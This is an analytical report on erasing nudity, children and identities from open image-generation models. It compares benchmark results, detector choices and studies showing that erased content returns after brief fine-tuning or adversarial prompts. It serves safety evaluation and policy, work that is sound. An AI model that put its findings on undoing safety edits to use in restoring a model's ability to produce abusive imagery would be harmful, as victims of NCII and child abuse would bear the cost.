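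The researchers then gave the editing model synthetic nude pictures and editing instructions. On the harder of two test sets, the unmodified model returned 402 nude pictures, and after removal with EraseAnything it returned 400. EraseAnything did reduce the number on the easier set. The researchers' own technique cut the 402 to 151, but it runs while the model makes a picture, so a home user could leave it out. These tests measured how often a model keeps nudity already in the picture. The classmate's photograph shows a clothed person, so the model would have to add the nudity, and removal might work better there.

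A developer could also try to remove the face itself. In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) edit the image encoder, the part of a portrait generator that turns an uploaded photograph into numbers. After the edit, a photograph of a chosen person produces a portrait of someone who looks different, while other people's photographs work much as before. The developer needs one picture of each protected person. A score that rewards changing the chosen faces and keeping everyone else's fell from 0.64 when the researchers protected one person to 0.55 when they protected five at once.

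That could suit a public figure who asks a company for protection. It is much less practical for schoolchildren, whose parents would have to know about every model and send each developer a photograph before release.

Hosted services have an advantage here because they can check the photograph and the instruction together, though they don't always do it well. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four editing systems on 5,940 pairs of pictures and instructions. Google's and OpenAI's systems blocked more than 80 percent of the harmful instructions, but less than a quarter of the neutral instructions that came with unsafe pictures. Both were most sensitive to the picture when it was sexual. An open model from Alibaba, run locally, refused nothing. This shows that the downloaded model had no working check on what people asked it to do. It doesn't show whether Alibaba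 had removed anything from the weights, because the test recorded only whether a system returned a picture, however harmless the result.

### Lawful pictures and uneven effects

Removing a concept usually affects related ones. Pictures contain several things, such as a face in an explicit photograph, and *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) warns that training on such pictures to remove a concept can also damage the model's ability to draw the harmless parts. *TILDE* (2026) describes a less visible loss, in which the model still draws harmless pictures but with less variety.

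*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how precisely 13 methods target nudity by comparing the fall in exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with the fall in other exposed body parts, such as feet, armpits and bellies. A precise method should reduce the first group much more. SalUn reduced the second group more, by about six percentage points, and the researchers concluded that the model had come to associate the whole body with nudity. The version of Erased Stable Diffusion meant for nudity reduced both groups about equally. The version that edits only the cross-attention layers was more precise, reducing the first group by about ten points more than the second.

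A model that has trouble generating bare feet and bellies is likely to also have trouble with pictures of sport, dance and physiotherapy. That is an inference, because Chen and colleagues counted body parts and didn't test professional uses. Yang, Li and colleagues accept that medical, artistic, educational and journalistic pictures must be judged in context, and recommend pairing their method with human oversight or moderation that can do this. They didn't measure how many such pictures their method blocks.

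The best evidence on uneven effects comes from filtering training data, which differs from removal but also takes away a concept that overlaps with others. When Creţu and colleagues filtered out children, requests for "mother" produced women who looked older. In models trained on one of their two datasets, requests for "woman" more often produced paintings and other stylised pictures. They also noticed, anecdotally, more mothers with head coverings. A more selective filter fixed some of these problems but created others. The standard measure of image quality mostly didn't change significantly, so a developer who relied on it could have missed these changes.

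Nudity removal may also affect women and men differently. Yang, Li and colleagues report that female nudity is over-represented in the unsafe pictures their models produce. If a developer uses a model's own output to train it to avoid nudity, the edit could be based mainly on women's bodies. It might then suppress harmless pictures of women more often and protect men less well. The researchers raise a general concern about bias but don't test for either effect.

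### Is over-removal an acceptable price?

A developer can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model doesn't have to draw everything. An artist who can't generate a nude can hire a life model or use a specialist tool, and a medical publisher can commission an illustrator. These burdens are modest compared with the harm to victims of NCII. Rochman lists post-traumatic stress, depression, lost work and suicide among the consequences.

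The reply is fairly convincing for nudity, because most everyday uses of an image generator don't need it and removing it addresses both kinds of abusive image. But the argument depends on the removal being precise. A method like SalUn removes much more than nudity, and most of the people affected never wanted a nude picture. The argument also requires that specialist tools exist and are lawful to offer. AlgorithmWatch wants strong safeguards, but also warns against treating every image generator as suspect and against overregulating open-source development.

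The reply is weaker for children. Parents, teachers, charities and advertisers routinely use pictures of children, and a model that can't draw them is hardly general-purpose. Removing children also gives incomplete protection. In a small test with three child actors, Creţu and colleagues found that filtering children out of the training data made no significant difference once someone had adapted the model to photographs of a particular child. A developer who has already removed nudity might still remove children as a second barrier, since either removal alone may fail.

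Removing names has fewer drawbacks, but it does almost nothing to protect the classmate. It makes sense as an additional edit for public figures. If a developer can make only one of the three edits, the case for removing nudity is the strongest, provided the edit is precise enough not to affect how the model depicts ordinary bodies.

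## How well removal holds in an unmodified model

Suppose the developer in the example release removes nudity, and a user runs the published file unchanged. In the broadest comparison so far, most ways of editing the weights cut nudity by about 65 to 85 percent on ordinary prompts. A few edits cut more but make other pictures somewhat worse, and prompts designed to defeat the edit can undo most of the reduction. Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model.

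### How a removal test works

Researchers run a fixed list of prompts through the original model and the edited one, ideally with the same starting noise. Software then checks each picture for nudity. If the original model produces N₀ nude pictures and the edited one produces N, the reduction is (N₀ − N)/N₀. A fall from 200 to 50 is a reduction of 75 percent, and a negative result means the edited model produced more nude pictures than the original. Many papers instead report the share of prompts that still produce nudity, where lower is better.

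Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, write the quantity behind these scores as an average:

R(M) = E[φ(M(p))], with p drawn from P

M is the edited model, p is a prompt drawn from a collection P, and φ is a detector that returns 1 if the picture shows nudity and 0 if it doesn't. R is the share of pictures that the detector flags. The researchers choose both P and φ, and different choices can give the same model a very different score.

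Researchers check how the edit affects unrelated pictures by running a second list of everyday captions through the model. They usually report Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the generated pictures with those of real photographs, and CLIPScore, which uses a separate model to measure how well each picture matches its caption. A lower FID and a higher CLIPScore are better.

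Neither number measures every effect of an edit. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of one edit that removes "car" but leaves "red car" intact, and another that removes "red car" but damages "red bus". The standard measures missed such effects. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found that existing methods do not adequately preserve the quality of pictures they were not meant to affect.

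### Thirteen methods compared

The most systematic evidence comes from *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. This is the published version of the study whose precision test showed that SalUn removed feet and bellies along with nudity. The researchers applied 13 removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on nudity, violence and horror. They used four lists totalling 5,637 prompts, which produced 8,015 pictures per model.

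Three people labelled every picture from the original model. They found nudity in 16 percent and at least one of the three themes in 42 percent. The researchers compared the results of several detectors with these labels and chose the one that matched them most closely, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture.

The table gives the percentage reduction compared with the original model. The first column of results comes from edits aimed at all three themes together, and the other columns come from edits aimed at nudity alone. "Hostile" prompts are designed to bring the removed content back.

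| Method | What it changes | All three themes | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, hostile prompts | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Weights | 64 | 83 | 74 | 18.1 | 25.5 |
| SelfD | Added layers | 56 | 74 | 10 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | Weights of the text encoder | 71 | 73 | 92 | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, nudity version | Weights | 5 | 69 | 44 | 15.3 | 25.3 |
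| Unified Concept Editing | Weights | 26 | 66 | 49 | 18.9 | 26.0 |
| MACE | Weights | 34 | 64 | 92 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| Concept ablation | Weights | 29 | 52 | 4 | 18.9 | 26.1 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention version | Weights | 8 | 48 | 11 | 19.0 | 25.6 |
| SPM | Added adapter | 6 | 8 | 1 | 19.2 | 26.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | Runtime only | 92 | 97 | 94 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | Runtime only | 80 | 91 | 51 | 20.9 | 25.6 |
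| Negative prompt | Runtime only | 72 | 83 | 6 | 20.4 | 25.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | Runtime only | 58 | 65 | 3 | 20.0 | 25.9 |

Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting has the best scores, but it is a runtime control, and Chen and colleagues call such methods potentially unsuitable for open-source release.

Among the methods that stay in the file, SalUn removed the most nudity on ordinary prompts. The version in the table was trained on 200 pictures. When trained on 1,000, it cut nudity by 97 to 100 percent on each of the four prompt lists, which is some of the strongest evidence in favour of removal. But other pictures got worse, with FID rising from 18.1 to 23.7, and SalUn was already the least precise method in the study. Extra pictures made almost no difference to MACE or concept ablation.

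Removal can become much less effective when developers target more content at once. Erased Stable Diffusion cut nudity by 69 percent when aimed at nudity alone, but cut unsafe content by only 5 percent when aimed at all three themes. In the broader test, MACE badly damaged the model, raising its FID to 51.2 and lowering its CLIPScore to 16.4. The researchers used the general settings recommended in each original paper and didn't tune them for each theme, so a developer who does might get better results than the table shows.

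No method scored best on every measure. In their overall ranking, Chen and colleagues describe AdvUnlearn and the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion as relatively stable. They recommend AdvUnlearn or MACE for high-risk uses, and Erased Stable Diffusion or SPM for image quality. But quality scores alone are a poor basis for judging a method, since SPM matched prompts better than any other method partly because it removed almost nothing.

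AdvUnlearn looks like the best of the permanent edits for resisting hostile prompts. It alternates between finding inputs that still produce the removed concept and training the model to resist them. This took about ten hours on one graphics processor, compared with two minutes for Unified Concept Editing. The edited model's images also matched everyday captions less closely.

Stable Diffusion 2.1, the one model in the study trained on filtered data, produced only 4 percent fewer nude pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.4 overall, and 16 percent more on one of the lists. Most of the edits reduced nude pictures far more. Version 2.1's result is surprising because people rarely build sexual models on the 2.x versions. But version 2.1 differs from 1.4 in more than its training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

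### Prompts that don't mention nudity

An earlier draft by Chen and colleagues also covered hateful and political content, and it separated explicit prompts from implicit ones. Both kinds had produced an unsafe picture in the original model, but only explicit prompts contained wording that a text classifier rated as highly toxic. In the largest list, 43 percent of the prompts were implicit and fewer than 1 percent were explicit.

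*SAGE* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that many methods keep erasing the same word and so fail on paraphrases and indirect references. The draft's results partly support this. Concept ablation cut unsafe pictures by 51 percent on explicit prompts and 41 percent on implicit ones, and Erased Stable Diffusion cut them by 47 and 37 percent. But MACE did better on implicit prompts, with a cut of 66 percent compared with 57 percent on explicit ones, possibly because it learns from marked regions of pictures and depends less on wording. AdvUnlearn also did slightly better on implicit prompts, at 83 percent compared with 80.

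These percentages probably overstate how well every method works. SPM scored about 30 percent on both kinds of prompt, although it reduced unsafe content by only about 5 percent over the full lists. Any edit changes which picture a given prompt produces, so some prompts that gave unsafe pictures now give safe ones, and others do the reverse. A test that includes only prompts that gave unsafe pictures before the edit counts the prompts that became safe but misses those that became unsafe.

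### How much hostile prompts matter

To test nudity removal, Chen and colleagues generated ten images from each of 150 hostile prompts. Concept ablation reduced nudity by 52 percent on ordinary prompts but by only 4 percent on hostile ones, and SelfD's reduction fell from 74 percent to 10 percent. Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing kept roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of their effect, and SalUn lost less. MACE and AdvUnlearn both did better on hostile prompts than on ordinary ones, each reducing nudity by 92 percent. In their draft, the researchers suggest that AdvUnlearn may have specialised too much in resisting hostile prompts, which made it perform worse on ordinary ones.

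A score of 92 percent doesn't mean the model is safer under attack, because hostile prompts produce much more nudity to begin with. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a detector flagged 63 to 89 percent of the unedited model's pictures, depending on which of four hostile prompt sets was used. A 92 percent cut from 63 percent leaves about 5 percent, while a 73 percent cut from the 16 percent found on ordinary prompts leaves about 4 percent. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different detectors and prompt sets, but the higher score goes with slightly more remaining nudity.

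A five percent chance per try is also high for someone who can keep trying. Under the formula Creţu and colleagues use for repeated attempts, that person has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one nude picture within 59 tries, or about five minutes at five seconds each. The edit would still stop many people who type a single careless prompt, but it would do much less against a determined abuser, even one who never changes the weights.

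### Evidence from newer models

Zhang and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the most widely used base model in this research. It was still the most widely used in shared testing tools in September 2026, when *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduced software that compares 12 techniques on nine measures. Eleven run on version 1.4, and the twelfth uses a related model. The researchers left even Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL to future work. Their tool makes comparisons fairer, but a developer releasing a model like Flux can't learn much from its leaderboard.

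Most tests on newer models appear in papers that introduce a new method. Farashah and colleagues tested theirs, TEA, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 and on FLUX.1 dev. TEA changes only the text encoder, and training takes seconds. It uses pairs of prompts that describe the same scene, one with nudity and the other with the person clothed. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoded versions apart, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training goal keeps the clothed prompts close to their original encoding.

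The researchers also prove a limit on how much nudity can remain. Let R₁ be the share of nude pictures on prompts that ask for nudity and R₀ the share on harmless prompts. Let g be the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable family can find between the two groups of encoded prompts. Then:

R₁ ≤ R₀ + g

If harmless prompts never produce nudity, and the best classifier flags 55 percent of one kind of prompt and 45 percent of the other, then R₁ is at most 10 percent. This explains why making the two kinds of prompt look alike should work. It isn't a guarantee for a released model, because the limit depends on every classifier in the family, while training uses one particular discriminator and a limited set of prompt pairs. The limit also applies only to prompts of the kind it describes.

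TEA's results are among the best for removing nudity from a newer model. On FLUX.1 dev, a common detector flagged nudity in 67.9 percent of pictures before the edit and 12.2 percent after it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, hostile prompts succeeded less often against TEA than against the other methods compared.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an even higher figure, a mean erasure rate of 96.83 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, with only a small fall in CLIPScore. A rival method reached 100 percent, but its pictures no longer matched their prompts. The mean covers objects and painters' styles as well as nudity, and objects may be easier to remove. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that after guns were removed from three early versions of Stable Diffusion, at most 4 percent of ordinary prompts and 10 percent of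 adversarial ones still produced a gun.

Some newer models also produce little nudity before any edit. On the standard list of 4,703 prompts, *EraseAnything++* counted 605 exposed body parts in pictures from the unedited FLUX.1 dev, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) counted 602 for the related FLUX.1 Schnell. One picture can contain several, so at most about 13 percent of the pictures had any. A low count after editing such a model may be due as much to the original model as to the edit.

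The closest evidence on a current commercial release is the outside testing that Black Forest Labs commissioned. Those results cover several rounds of training, so nobody can tell how much a particular edit contributed.

### Why the scores disagree

Most researchers detect nudity with NudeNet, free software that looks for exposed body parts and gives each finding a confidence score. Chen and colleagues compared its results with human labels on a set of pictures and found it was right about 82 percent of the time. Only 16 percent of the pictures contained nudity, so software that never flagged anything would have been right 84 percent of the time.

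Nudity detectors can miss nudity and can also raise false alarms. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a detector on pictures that people could easily recognise as nude or harmless. The detector missed 21 percent of the nudity in one collection and 25 percent in another. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures that an edited model made from hostile prompts, but a stricter check found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them. The stricter check was designed to avoid false alarms, so it may have missed some borderline pictures.

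How successful an edit appears can depend on the detector, so a developer could truthfully advertise different reductions for the same edit. Farashah and colleagues ran two detectors on the same Flux pictures. NudeNet flagged 67.9 percent before the edit and 12.2 percent after it, a reduction of 82 percent. LlavaGuard, a model that judges whether a picture is unsafe, flagged 11.5 percent before the edit and 0.3 percent after it, a reduction of 97 percent.

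Researchers also choose how confident the detector must be before a finding counts. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) used a threshold of 0.45, *Beyond Text Prompts* used 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* raised it to 0.8 to reduce false alarms. Grebe and colleagues used 0.6 to score their pictures but 0.2 to decide what to censor in print, which is sensible because missing a nude picture matters more when the aim is to hide it from readers. A regulator concerned about victims might also prefer the lower threshold.

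The list of body parts matters even more. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* counts six: male and female breasts, male and female genitals, buttocks and anus. *Beyond Text Prompts* adds feet, armpits and bellies. *ScaleErasure* (2026) gives the full breakdown for a newer autoregressive model. Before any edit, 711 of the 1,042 body parts found were feet, armpits or bellies.

On that model, Unified Concept Editing cut the total across all nine categories from 1,042 to 646, but nearly all of the fall came from armpits. The total for the six explicit categories rose from 331 to 358. Exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303 and exposed genitals from 3 to 22. Erased Stable Diffusion cut the explicit total from 331 to 91, so its success doesn't depend on whether researchers count all nine categories or only the explicit six.

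Results vary with the prompt list, even with the same detector and settings. In the study by Chen and colleagues, MACE reduced nudity by 50 percent on one ordinary list and 82 percent on another. Rankings for precision also depend on the formula used. The earlier draft measured precision by how far explicit body parts fell as a share of all exposed parts, and the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion ranked first. The published version subtracted the percentage reduction in other parts from the percentage reduction in explicit ones, and the same setting ranked ninth out of 13.

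Suppose a model produces 100 explicit and 100 other exposed parts, and an edit reduces these to 2 and 6. The edit has cut explicit parts by 98 percent and other parts by 94 percent, a difference of only four points. Yet the explicit share falls from 50 to 25 percent, which makes the edit look precise.

Xie and colleagues identify robustness and practical effectiveness as particular gaps in current testing. If a developer cites one score as proof of compliance, that score means little without the model version, the prompts, the detector, its threshold and the body parts it counted. A result from Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows that a technique can work, but the developer's own model may respond differently. Even a careful test of the released model applies only until someone fine-tunes it.

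## What happens to removal when the weights are changed

In the example release, a third party fine-tunes the developer's model on sexual images and uploads the result. Many people fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, such as drawing their own dog or copying a cartoon style. Either kind of training can bring back content the developer removed. Some newer edits survive fine-tuning better, but the published tests mostly involve short, harmless training.

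### Nudity can return after harmless training

Experiments from late 2024 suggested that concepts removed with Erased Stable Diffusion can return after further training, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* still described them as irrecoverable in early 2025. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used the method to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the model on harmless cartoon pictures. When both steps used adapters, the share of images that a classifier rated unsafe rose from 3.9 to 20.0 percent, and the share showing nudity rose from 0.7 to 5.8 percent. When both steps changed the model's full weights, the unsafe share rose only from 9.2 to 13.6 percent, and in a mixed case it fell slightly.

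The unsafe share reached 70 percent in some runs with SDD, a more aggressive removal method. Larger training sets generally weakened the removal more in the end, but even very small ones weakened it early on.

A result with FLUX.1 dev suggests that fine-tuning restores something the model already knew. When the prompt asked for a signature, 3 percent of the model's pictures carried one before fine-tuning and 25 percent did afterwards, although the new training pictures contained no such signatures. The model also drew more undressed figures, but Kim and colleagues give only examples of this and no count.

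*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) compared seven removal methods. One test removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. With Erased Stable Diffusion as the removal method, a face-recognition program identified the removed celebrities in 14 percent of the model's pictures before fine-tuning and 95 percent afterward. With MACE, the figure rose from 4 to 39 percent, and with Unified Concept Editing it stayed below 1 percent. This is a harder test than fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, because portraits of other celebrities are fairly similar to the removed content.

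The same researchers also removed self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. Unified Concept Editing was again stable, but 65 percent of its test pictures were unsafe even before fine-tuning. For Erased Stable Diffusion, the unsafe share rose from 55 to 84 percent. With some methods, an erased object appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. A person who fine-tunes a model for innocent reasons might therefore see removed content without requesting it, although the researchers showed this only for everyday objects.

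*Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) gives the most direct figures on nudity. It removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then trained each resulting model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog, once with each of three common kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity, with the range across the three kinds.

| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Hostile prompts, before | Hostile prompts, after | FID before fine-tuning (lower is better) |
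|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 44 | 34–57 | 76 | 76–91 | 33.0 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 28 | 53–58 | 86 | 89–90 | 37.2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52 | 70–83 | 94 | 92–95 | 33.4 |
| SPM | 44 | 52–60 | 92 | 94–96 | 33.4 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 | 17–30 | 12 | 54–77 | 35.4 |
| ResAlign | 12 | 12–14 | 38 | 38–40 | 37.0 |
| SHACE | 2 | 2–6 | 14 | 26–32 | 33.1 |

The detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so the figures overstate how many pictures were explicit. Changes in the figures are still informative because the researchers scored every model the same way. Unified Concept Editing, which was very stable in the celebrity test, roughly doubled its nudity rate here. Co-Erasing is the most awkward case for a regulator because it tied for the best score on ordinary prompts at release, but after a short round of training on dog photographs it produced nudity on up to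 30 percent of ordinary prompts and 77 percent of hostile ones. A regulator can therefore learn little from a good score on the published file about how long the removal will last.

### Why removal comes undone

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error on the new pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear diffusion model, that some of the removed content must return whenever that direction overlaps with the part of the model that the removal suppressed. There is no overlap only if the two are at an exact right angle, which is unlikely in a model with billions of weights.

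Training on harmless pictures can push the weights a long way back towards the removed content, even if only a small part of the training signal points that way. This can happen when the error on those pictures grows very little as the weights move in that direction. Let g be the part of the signal that points towards the removed content, and let k be the curvature, or how sharply the error grows when the weights move that way. In the simplest case, where the error follows a parabola, training shifts the weights by g/k. If g and k are both 1, the shift is 1. If g is 0.01 and k is 0.001, the shift is 10.

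In line with this account, Kim and colleagues found that nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the pictures took on the cartoon style. They also found signs that the new adapter had learned roughly the reverse of the removal. They infer that the weights first drift back towards their original values and only then adapt to the new pictures. That is plausible if, as the tests of unfinished images suggested, most edits break the connection between a request and a picture but leave the model able to draw the picture.

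Someone who wants the content back can train the model on it directly. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which as few as 20 training steps on harmful images largely restored a model's ability to generate unsafe images. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that concepts removed with Erased Stable Diffusion or Unified Concept Editing came back with high visual fidelity after very little further training.

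### Models that never learned the content

If removal leaves the ability in the weights, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. The fullest test of this approach is the December 2025 study by Creţu and colleagues, who filtered images of children out of training sets and measured how hard it then was to generate such images.

One definition of security uses a game, a device borrowed from cryptography. The abuser first alters the model M with some method T to get M′ = T(M). The abuser then picks a prompt p and starting noise z, and the altered model produces an image x = M′(p, z). A labelling function L describes the image, and the abuser wins if the description matches what the abuser wanted. T can also leave the model unchanged, so the game covers both closed services and downloaded files.

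A perfectly secure model would resist every possible T, p and z. Nobody can prove that a model does this or test every combination, so the researchers count the attempts an abuser needs for a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a substitute. They filtered out the concept of a child and let glasses stand in for sexual conduct, which the model could still learn from pictures of adults. They chose glasses partly because, like nudity, glasses can affect whether viewers recognise a person as a child.

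The filter combined a model that answers questions about pictures with a keyword search of the captions. In a hand-labelled sample from one dataset, it caught 93.9 percent of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35 percent of those without. In a sample from the other dataset, it caught only 87.3 percent. A better combination for that dataset was too expensive to run on all of it. The researchers estimated that filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset, which originally had 2.3 million pictures, and about 519,000 in the larger one, which originally had 34.3 million.

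They then trained image networks from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, using the same starting weights, image order and random noise for both. Human raters judged whether the resulting images showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made a measurable difference when nobody altered the model. Raters were significantly less confident that they were seeing such a child, and the children looked older. But an abuser with a list of ordinary prompts needed at most 12 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success on the model from the smaller dataset, and at most 9 on the model from the larger one. Needing 12 attempts means that a little over one in five succeeds. With prompts refined by software, the numbers fell to 9 and 7.

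Fine-tuning removed most of the filtering's remaining effect. After 16 minutes of further training on one graphics processor, the filtered model from the larger dataset needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the other filtered model needed one more. The children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those from unfiltered models. Adapting a model to photographs of one particular child took 36 minutes, after which the filtering made no significant difference.

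A better filter would not have solved this. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. The character resembles a cat, which the model could already draw, so other missing concepts may be harder to add. But children also resemble things that a filtered model can draw, especially adults.

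The researchers conclude that filtering out pictures of children gives closed models limited protection and open models none. The results support the conclusion about closed models, since the filter alone adds only a few attempts, though a service could notice and block repeated ones. The conclusion about open models is slightly too harsh, because someone who downloads a filtered model and doesn't alter it faces the same obstacle as a customer of a closed service. But the filter gives almost no protection against anyone willing to spend fifteen minutes on further training. Both conclusions come from tests that used a substitute concept and fairly small models. The researchers expect larger models to make children easier to generate, because more pictures get past the filter and the models combine concepts better.

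None of these studies puts removal and filtering through the same further training, so comparing their percentages doesn't show which is stronger. The two probably fail in different ways. Removed content can return after further training on pictures of dogs because the model can still produce it. A model trained on perfectly filtered data never learned to produce the content, so someone would have to train it on pictures of that content. Filtering should therefore protect better against accidental return, at least when the filter catches nearly everything. Both methods look weak against deliberate retraining. A developer can also use them together.

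### Edits designed to last

Researchers have tried for some years to remove content in ways that later training can't easily undo. An early method, IMMA, adjusts the weights in advance so that unauthorised fine-tuning works less well. Li, Gu and colleagues tested another method, LCFDSD, and found that it made harmless pictures noticeably worse and improved only slightly on ordinary removal.

Their own method, ResAlign, simulates fine-tuning during the removal itself. It looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

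L(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L(θ′) − L(θ)]

L is the negative of the model's error on a set of unsafe pictures, so a low value means the model draws them badly. R measures how far the model has moved from the original on harmless prompts. θ′ is the weights after simulated fine-tuning, and α and β set how much each part counts. Suppose the error on unsafe pictures is 10 after removal but falls to 4 after the simulated fine-tuning. L then rises from −10 to −4, so the term in square brackets is 6. Penalising this increase steers the method towards weights from which the unsafe ability is harder to recover.

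Tracking every step of the simulated training would take too much memory. Li, Gu and colleagues therefore treat θ′ as the point that best fits the new pictures without straying far from θ:

θ′ = the weights w that minimise F(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / 2γ

F is the error on the new pictures, and γ sets how far the weights can move from their starting values. The simplification suits short fine-tuning, which keeps the weights close to those values, but it may suit long or aggressive training less well. The method also needs unsafe pictures to train on, so a developer couldn't apply it directly to CSAM without possessing illegal material.

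Li, Gu and colleagues say that ResAlign stays effective even when the fine-tuning data contains harmful pictures. When other researchers tested it with dog photographs, the rate of nudity on ordinary prompts never rose above 14 percent, which supports the milder claim that ResAlign stays effective after harmless fine-tuning. The method was less steady when the removed concept was guns. After one kind of fine-tuning, hostile prompts succeeded 56 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. ResAlign also had one of the worst image-quality scores in the comparison before any fine-tuning.

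*Erased but Recoverable* introduces SHACE, a removal method based on the network's attention heads, the parallel units that control which parts of the input are combined. Fine-tuning changes some heads a great deal and others very little. SHACE finds the 30 most stable heads, freezes them, and removes the content by editing the rest of the network. The reasoning is that later training tends to return the stable heads to their original behaviour, so an edit made there would not last.

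The results are good but only partly support the explanation, because freezing some heads seems to matter more than which ones are frozen. With no frozen heads, the share of ordinary prompts that produced a gun rose from 0 to 34 percent after fine-tuning. With the 30 most stable heads frozen, it rose from 0 to 6 percent. With 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads frozen, it ended at 4 percent. Freezing the stable heads gave a much lower final score on hostile prompts, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning.

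SHACE's image quality before fine-tuning was about the same as Erased Stable Diffusion's, so making removal more durable need not reduce image quality much. The bigger doubt is that SHACE has been tested against so little fine-tuning. The nudity test stopped at 200 steps. A test with guns went to 600 steps, after which 8 percent of ordinary prompts and 14 percent of hostile ones produced guns. The fine-tuning in the child-filtering study ran for 5,000 steps and took only 16 minutes. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but someone could clearly run many more than 600 in an evening. The SHACE paper acknowledges that neither this method nor others like it offer a general guarantee against someone who deliberately trains the model on the removed concept.

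Patronus is a more ambitious defence. It alters the decoder, the part that expands the compressed result into a full picture, so that unsafe content comes out blank or corrupted. It also tries to make the rest of the model resist retraining. In the *Patronus* preprint, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) wrote that malicious fine-tuning would not compromise the model. In the September journal version, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) claim only better resistance to the fine-tuning attacks "evaluated in this work". A regulator should read any claim of tamper resistance as limited to the attacks tested, since nobody can test every way of training a model.

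Kim and colleagues propose a simpler method for people who fine-tune models in good faith. They keep the removal in a separate adapter, take it off during fine-tuning so that the new training can't undo it, and put it back afterwards. They report that this preserves safety better than ordinary fine-tuning. A company that customises models for clients could use this method, but in an open release anyone can leave out the adapter.

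Resistance to harmless training is useful in itself. Someone who adapts a model for a children's story app doesn't want nudity to reappear and may never think to test for it. ResAlign and SHACE offer that person protection, even if neither would stop the third party in the example release.

### Does raising the cost deter people?

A developer can fairly argue that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. Many people who would type a request into a ready-made program won't learn to train a model. If removal stops most of them, it prevents harm even though an expert can undo it. A bored teenager may be a greater threat to the classmate in the example release than an expert is.

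Some evidence supports this. The search of Civitai found over a thousand times as many results for the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion as for the filtered 2.x versions, although filtering may not explain the whole gap. The Grok episode suggests that many people will make such images when they only have to post a public reply. Even Creţu and colleagues, who are sceptical of filtering, say the aim should be a model that offenders no longer find useful, and don't ask for absolute prevention.

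But studies of fine-tuning measure what a model can do, so they don't show how many people give up. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing two releases of the same model, one with nudity removed and one without. They could record how soon someone publishes a restored version, how many people download it, and how many abusive images come from each release. An experiment with a harmless removed concept could show what share of ordinary users stop at the first failed prompt, look for another model or learn to fine-tune. If most stopped, the argument would be much stronger. The time a change takes also matters for the EU's test of safeguards, where the question will be whether 16 minutes of training is a "significant technical modification".

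Ready-made modified models are the main difficulty. In the formula from the child-filtering study, an abuser spends t₁ on altering the model and t₂ × Q on generating images. That describes someone who works alone. If one person alters the model and N people use the result, the average cost per user is:

t₁/N + t₂ × Q

Spread across 10,000 users, 16 minutes of training averages about a tenth of a second each. If a tamper-resistant edit raised the training time to 1,000 hours, the average would still be only six minutes. In practice, most users do no training, because one person retrains the model and gives the file away. Only that person needs the skill, so a barrier that stops 99 percent of people from retraining a model may stop very few from obtaining a retrained one.

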